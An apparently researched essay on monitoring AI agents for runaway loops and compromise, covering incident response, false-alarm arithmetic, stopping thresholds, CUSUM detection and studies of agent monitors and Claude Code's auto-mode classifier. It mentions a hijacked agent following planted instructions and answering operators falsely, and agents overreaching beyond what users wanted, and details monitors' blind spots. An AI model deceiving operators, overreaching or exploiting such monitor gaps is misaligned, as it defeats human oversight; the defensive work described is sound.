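Operators who suspect a compromise should cut off access first, because a thief who has copied a key can use it without the agent. They should revoke that key and any other credentials the agent could read, block connections to unfamiliar destinations, and save the logs before anyone deletes the run or rebuilds the computer. Stopping to ask the agent for an explanation gives the thief more time, and an agent following planted instructions might ignore the question or answer falsely.

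Often the operator won't know whether the problem is a runaway loop or a compromise. If a short delay is acceptable, pausing the agent and all its sub-agents is a useful test. If requests keep arriving after any automatic retries have had time to finish, something else is probably using the key, and the operator should revoke it at once. This test needs a live record of requests, because charges can arrive late. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose reported charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted every key. The rise could have come from continuing requests or from delayed billing for earlier ones.

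If the requests stop when the operator pauses the agent, the agent was probably sending them, but a hijacked agent would stop too. So before resuming it, the operator has to check what the agent read just before its behaviour changed, where it sent data, and whether it used any credentials its owner had not supplied.

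## How false alarms trade against missed runaways

Some alarms will be about agents that were working properly, whether the operator responds by sending a message or by ending the run. The number of these false alarms depends as much on how rare runaways are as on how good the detector is.

### Rare problems and tired readers

Three numbers determine the precision of a detector. They are the base rate b, the recall r, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of diligent runs that set off an alarm:

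```
precision = b × r / ( b × r + (1 − b) × f )
```

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula to attacks on computers. Its example is a small office whose machines write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, so one entry in 50,000 comes from an intruder. A detector that caught every intruder entry and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intruder entries, with the same false-alarm rate, precision would fall only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the share of attacks it catches does.

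The same problem affects agents. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and ten of them become runaway loops. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 9.5 of the ten on average and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be for real runaways. The table shows results for the same detector with different numbers of runaways.

| Runaways per 10,000 runs | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
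|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

With ten runaways a day, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because many of their runs fail. The repeated-error alarm based on Li and colleagues' data had 90% recall and a 72% false-alarm rate, and one in five of its alerts was correct. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate for runaways, and only one run in 1,000 was a runaway, about one in 800 of its alerts would be correct.

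Spending ten minutes on each of the company's 109 daily alarms would take 18 hours a day. Axelsson expected people to start ignoring a detector that was usually wrong, but had to rely on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested this experimentally in computer security.

Anthropic has since run a related study, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands as they worked. At one point, the researchers replaced a command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, so the figures may exaggerate the problem. But the decline during a session is what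 Axelsson predicted.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A detector can be wrong most of the time and still be worth obeying. The usual rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out in general form, is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a run is a runaway, C_false the cost of stopping a diligent run, and C_missed the cost of letting a runaway continue. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

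```
expected cost of stopping    = (1 − p) × C_false
expected cost of continuing  = p × C_missed

stop if  p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)
```

If a false stop costs $20 and a missed runaway costs $2,000, stopping a run is worthwhile when the probability that it is a runaway exceeds 20/2,020, or about 1%. The company should therefore stop a run at every alarm, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. Each day, this policy would cost about $2,000 in false stops and prevent $19,000 in losses. If there were only one runaway a day, it would cost $2,000 and save $1,900, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

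If a false stop instead destroys a day's work worth $1,000, the threshold rises to 33%, and stopping at every alarm would cost almost $100,000 a day to prevent the same $19,000 in losses. The company could look for a detector with a tenth as many false alarms, but it might be easier to save the agent's work regularly so that a stopped run can resume. That would bring the cost of a false stop back towards $20.

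The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If a loop has already spent $1,500 of the $2,000 when the alarm goes off, stopping it can save only $500, and the threshold rises to 20/520, or nearly 4%. A late alarm therefore needs to be more reliable than an early one. But Mandiant's accounting agent cost about $830 a minute, so waiting another minute for better evidence would have cost about as much as 41 false stops at $20 each.

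Some studies measure this tradeoff directly, though on test tasks and for failing runs in general, not runaways specifically. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run when the model itself predicted it could not finish within its budget. With GPT-5.2, this saved 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, with a false-abort rate of 6.6%. With Claude Opus, it saved 28%, with a false-abort rate of 2.2%. Which result is better depends on how much a finished task is worth compared with the tokens.

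Stopping an agent by mistake can do harm even if the agent can start again. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied restarts using 147,002 recorded attempts at programming tasks. They used a statistical model to predict failure after 20,000 tokens, and calculated what would have happened if the least promising half of the attempts had started afresh. With a total limit of 75,000 tokens, one combination of agent and model solved 46.2% of the tasks when left alone and 41.5% with restarts. Leaving the agent alone solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried.

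The predictor had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it ranked them no better than chance. It therefore stopped good and bad attempts alike, and each new attempt had fewer tokens left. Most of these failures were probably not runaway loops, which should be easier to recognise, but the study shows how a detector can look informative and still stop the wrong runs.

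Restarting a stopped run works better when the agent's earlier edits are kept. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) tested a similar monitor that, at a 25% false-positive rate, caught 68.3% of failing runs and saved 49% of all tokens. One model solved 66.6% of its tasks without the monitor, 66.8% when stopped runs restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when they kept the earlier edits.

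### How quickly evidence builds up

An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare. In the company with ten runaways a day, a second alarm on the same run would raise the probability of a runaway from 8.7% to 90% if the two alarms were independent. They seldom would be, because the same event, such as an unusually large batch of invoices, could set off both.

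CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for adding up evidence over time. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. At each step, it compares how probable the latest observation x would be if the agent were looping, p1(x), with how probable it would be if the agent were working normally, p0(x):

```
S(t) = max( 0,  S(t−1) + ln( p1(x) / p0(x) ) )

raise an alarm when S(t) ≥ h
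```

Suppose 10% of an agent's calls fail when it is working and 50% fail when it is stuck. Each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the sum, and each success subtracts 0.59. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay detection of a later loop.

The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur. Suppose the operator requires an average of at least γ (gamma) steps between them. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) restates the classical result that setting h to ln(γ) guarantees this. For γ = 10,000, h is 9.21, and six failures in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

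Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, worked out in 1971 how fast any such method could be. Some of Lorden's early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount. Lorden's problem, in the form that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives it, is to minimise the worst-case average delay among all methods that average at least γ steps between false alarms. When γ is large, the answer is approximately:

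```
shortest average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two behaviours are. Once the agent is looping, each step adds D to the sum on average, before the floor at zero applies. D is about 0.5 if the failure rate rises from 10% to 50%, and about 0.05 if it rises from 10% to 21%.

| Steps between false alarms (γ) | Delay if D = 0.5 | Delay if D = 0.05 |
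|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 steps | 184 steps |
| 400,000 | 26 steps | 258 steps |

The second row matters for long runs. With γ at 10,000, a diligent run of 4,000 steps has roughly a one in three chance of triggering a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a γ of about 400,000. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same point about text, where a reply of 120 tokens gives a detector 120 chances to be wrong. A published false-alarm rate therefore means little unless it is labeled as per step or per run.

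In this theory, making false alarms 40 times rarer adds only 40% to the delay. A more informative signal has a much larger effect, since a tenfold increase in D cuts the delay by 90%. At the average cost per call of Mandiant's accounting agent, 18 steps would cost about $61 and 184 steps about $614.

### Where agents depart from the theory

The simple form of the theory assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's failures come in clusters. CUSUM would count each failed test during an ordinary software repair as new evidence of a loop, so false alarms would be far more frequent than γ implies.

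The theory also requires knowing what both behaviours look like, and nobody has a reliable description of every loop. Itkin measured how much this can delay detection in a related problem, spotting the moment when a language model starts to make things up. With γ at 100, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the missed cases, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

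*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to agents in a study of 2,823 runs, many with deliberately planted faults. The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so it has no description of a loop. It predicts each step from the previous ones and adds up its prediction errors. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the collection of runs.

The monitor's weak point was false alarms. In one comparison, it flagged 17% of healthy runs. It flagged 36% when a setting made the model's replies more random, even with a baseline from runs at the same setting. When Dubey applied one model's baseline to another model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75%. Even at 17%, a company with 10,000 healthy runs a day would get about 1,700 false alarms daily.

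An alarm can also correctly detect a change that isn't a fault. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a detector raised alarms on 29 of 45 fault-free data streams. It was comparing them with an older period when demand was different, and its purpose was to report when that reference no longer fitted, so the 64% figure should not be read as a simple false-alarm rate. CUSUM could likewise correctly detect that the wholesaler's diligent agent was behaving unusually, which would be no reason to stop it.

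Runaway loops suit the theory in one respect, because they last long enough for evidence to build up. Dubey also tested the monitor on another team's collection of agent failures, where 61% of the runs ended within three steps of going wrong. The monitor caught about 5% of all the failures, but 51% of those with at least nine steps left after going wrong. A compromise may leave even less time, since one call can send a file to an outsider.

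Dubey got better results from simple checks that need no baseline. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On a fresh set of 120 runs, these checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, or 460 false alarms a day for the same company. The evidence is stronger for a further check, which tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%, and it caught 44% of the planted loops.

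### Ten false alarms a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) evaluates detectors by how many alarms people can read. The November study ranks each detector's alarms by score and counts how many attacks it finds before it exceeds ten false alarms a day. Canale simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. It produces about 415,000 log events a day and includes 26 kinds of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them.

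| Detector | Attacks found at its own setting | False alarms a day at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (fixed patterns of known bad behaviour) | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Combined signals | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals with tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with links between related accounts and devices | 71% | 19 | 71% |

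Signatures found the most attacks and were useless within the limit. The combined detectors did better because they gave less weight to rules that fire often. Here f is the number of times a rule fires in a day:

```
weight    = score / (1 + f/10)
new risk  = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)
```

A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if the rule fires 90 times. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each bring an account's risk to 0.75, above the alarm level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours unless new signals arrive. For agents, giving less weight to rules that fire often would reduce the effect of a rule that reacts to every burst of retries, but could also hide a common kind of loop.

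When Canale increased the number of people and the traffic tenfold, the share of attacks that one combined detector found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. A limit of ten false alarms a day allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in a company with 10,000 runs a day, but only 0.01% in one with 100,000. The detectors cost less than a tenth of a cent per million events, so computing power was not the obstacle.

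Canale then asked language models to review the alarms and close the false ones. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms they saw, cutting the number from 33 a day to about three. But they also closed real alarms, losing 12 to 17 (31% to 44%) of the 39 attacks the detector had found. In the simulation, they removed about three or four false alarms for each attack lost, which is a bad trade. If a company's detector found one real attack a month, models with the same error rates would remove about 900 false alarms a month at a 31% to 44% risk of losing that attack, which some companies might accept.

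Restricting the model's authority worked better. In Canale's complete system, the most serious alarms went straight to people, and the model could close others only if it was highly confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in the first three simulated companies, and four of the 23 in three new ones. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held out while tuning the rules.

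Results on real logs were poor. In 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found the testers' attacks only once, even with a limit of 100 false alarms a day. In records from a US defence research programme, a combined detector found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day, and no detector found any attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. The simulation had complete logs and reliable links between people, devices and programs, so Canale regards its positive results as a best case.

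These figures all concern attacks, and none of the 26 types is an agent stuck in a loop. A loop might be easier to find because it repeats itself and nobody is trying to hide it, or harder to find with these detectors because the agent uses its own key on its usual systems. The study is good evidence that people's attention limits detection, but it doesn't measure recall or false-alarm rates for runaway detectors.

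### What field data exist

No published study appears to report both the false alarm rate and the miss rate of a runaway detector on agents in ordinary use. Hou and colleagues counted both false alerts and missed flaws, but they examined source code rather than running agents. Dubey studied running agents, as did Li and colleagues, but on tasks that researchers had set.

The closest thing to field data is about overreach, where an agent tries to do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach.

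| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and misses more than twice as common. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate of dangerous calls, which Anthropic does not give. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 7,800 false blocks for each extra miss, so it would be worthwhile unless a miss were more than about 7,800 times as harmful as a false block. The miss rate is also uncertain, since the result from 52 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

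At that base rate, only about 2% of blocks would be correct. The system can tolerate this because a false block normally causes only one retry, after which the agent looks for another way to do the job. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the run if no one is available. A diligent run of 4,000 calls would receive about 16 false blocks on average. If these were independent, the run would have a 19% chance of reaching 20 and stopping unnecessarily.

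Anthropic's August announcement gives newer results for dangerous commands but no new false-alarm rate. The check blocked 89% of the commands that researchers had planted for the 1,053 testers. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a blocked action, which the announcement presents as evidence that the check was useful and did not slow legitimate work. The figure can't support either conclusion unless we know how many of the blocks were correct.

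The lack of data has practical causes. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had seen agents misbehave in real companies, but they could not release the logs and considered such events too rare for statistics, so they generated 9,429 artificial runs for *StepShield*. They also mention the ethical problem of running malicious agents on purpose. That is much less of an obstacle for loops, because an operator can safely create one by giving an agent a test invoice that the accounting service will always reject.

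### How to measure both errors

A useful study would need people to label runs as diligent or runaway, including runs that raised no alarm, since recall depends on those too. In the company with 10,000 runs a day, the detector would miss one runaway every two days among nearly 20,000 runs that raised no alarm, so reviewers would be very unlikely to find it by reading those runs at random. Since runaways cost money, reviewers could start with the most expensive of those runs and add a random sample to see what that approach misses.

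The study would also have to be large. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 60 runaways, or 60,000 runs if one run in 1,000 is a runaway. Planted loops could produce enough cases more quickly, but they would only test the detector on the kinds of loop somebody thought to plant. The people who set the tasks should supply some of the labels, because an outsider may not know whether they wanted 300 invoices checked twice.

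It is hard to count how often a detector stops good work, because no one can tell whether a stopped run would have finished. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings of complete runs. For each possible stop, they subtracted the original run's success from the average success of its possible replacements. An operator could do something similar by having the detector record alarms for a few weeks without acting on them. If that is too risky, the operator could let a random sample of flagged runs continue under a firm spending limit. The results should include the value of the work lost, since a false stop at invoice 3,699 may do less harm than one halfway through a payment.

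Detection delay should be measured from the first step that no longer advanced the task, and alarms before that point should not count as successes. In a test by Felicia and colleagues, one set of 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% came within three steps after the harmful action began, about the same as for alarms at random times.

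The delay should also be measured in money, because ten minutes of a loop can cost less than a dollar or thousands of dollars. A detector that catches cheap loops quickly and expensive ones slowly could have a short average delay and still allow large losses. Loops it never catches should count at their full cost, because if they were left out, a detector would look faster when it missed more of the difficult cases.

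Finally, researchers should fix the alarm threshold before the test begins. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies and applied them to seven others, the better detectors still averaged about ten false alarms a day. But each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven companies, even though the same program had generated all the companies.
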